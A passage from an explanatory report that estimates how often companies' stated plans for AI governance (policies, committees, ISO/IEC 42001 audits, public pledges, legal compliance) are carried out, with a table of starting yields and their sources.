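The estimate is quite different if any AI audit counts, including a few AI controls added to an existing security audit. A net yield of 20% to 60% seems reasonable because such an audit is much easier to arrange. Applying that yield to the full 76% gives a range of 15% to 46%. This excludes companies that had already had such an audit by January 2025. The range is based entirely on judgement, and only a follow-up survey by A-LIGN could check it.

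### Starting discounts

The table gives a starting point for each type of statement. The two-point margin for expected AI use comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The yields for committees, guidelines, roles and training are Australian results after shrinkage, with k = 1.5. The table shows negative results after shrinkage as zero, because one pair of surveys is too little evidence to predict a decline.

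The percentages for surveys are net yields. Multiplying the planned share by the net yield and adding the result to the current share gives the forecast. The percentages for pledges and legal duties are the chance that a company will do what it said. Two editions of the same survey, with the same wording and similar samples, are a better guide than any row in the table.

| Statement | Starting assumption | Basis |
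|---|---|---|
| Official survey: business expects to be using AI in six months | Use the expected share itself, give or take two points | Data, mostly from years when AI use was growing |
| Official survey: business plans to use AI in the next 12 months | Use the planned share and add two to five points while use is growing quickly | Data from two Canadian comparisons |
| Plan for a written AI policy | 10% to 25% after one year, at least 40% after three | Data on policies, with assumptions about how many organisations had planned one |
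| Plan for an AI committee or guidelines | 10% to 20% after one year | Data from one pair of Australian surveys |
| Plan for impact assessments | 8% after one year | Data from the same surveys |
| Plan for AI governance roles or developer training | 0% after one year | Data from the same surveys |
| Plan for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, reported by a company that sells audits | 5% after two years | Judgement, checked against an industry estimate |
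| "High priority" or a general plan to strengthen AI governance | 0% | Judgement |
| Plan backed by a signed contract with an auditor or customer | 60% to 80% by the contract date | Judgement |
| Public pledge to publish a document by a fixed date | 55% to 60% | Data from 20 AI developers |
| Public pledge to publish a document with demanding conditions | 30% | Data from the same developers |
| Company expects to comply with a law by its deadline | 35% if only full compliance counts, 75% if "close to compliant" does, with a separate forecast for a postponement | Data from two surveys on the GDPR, with different samples |
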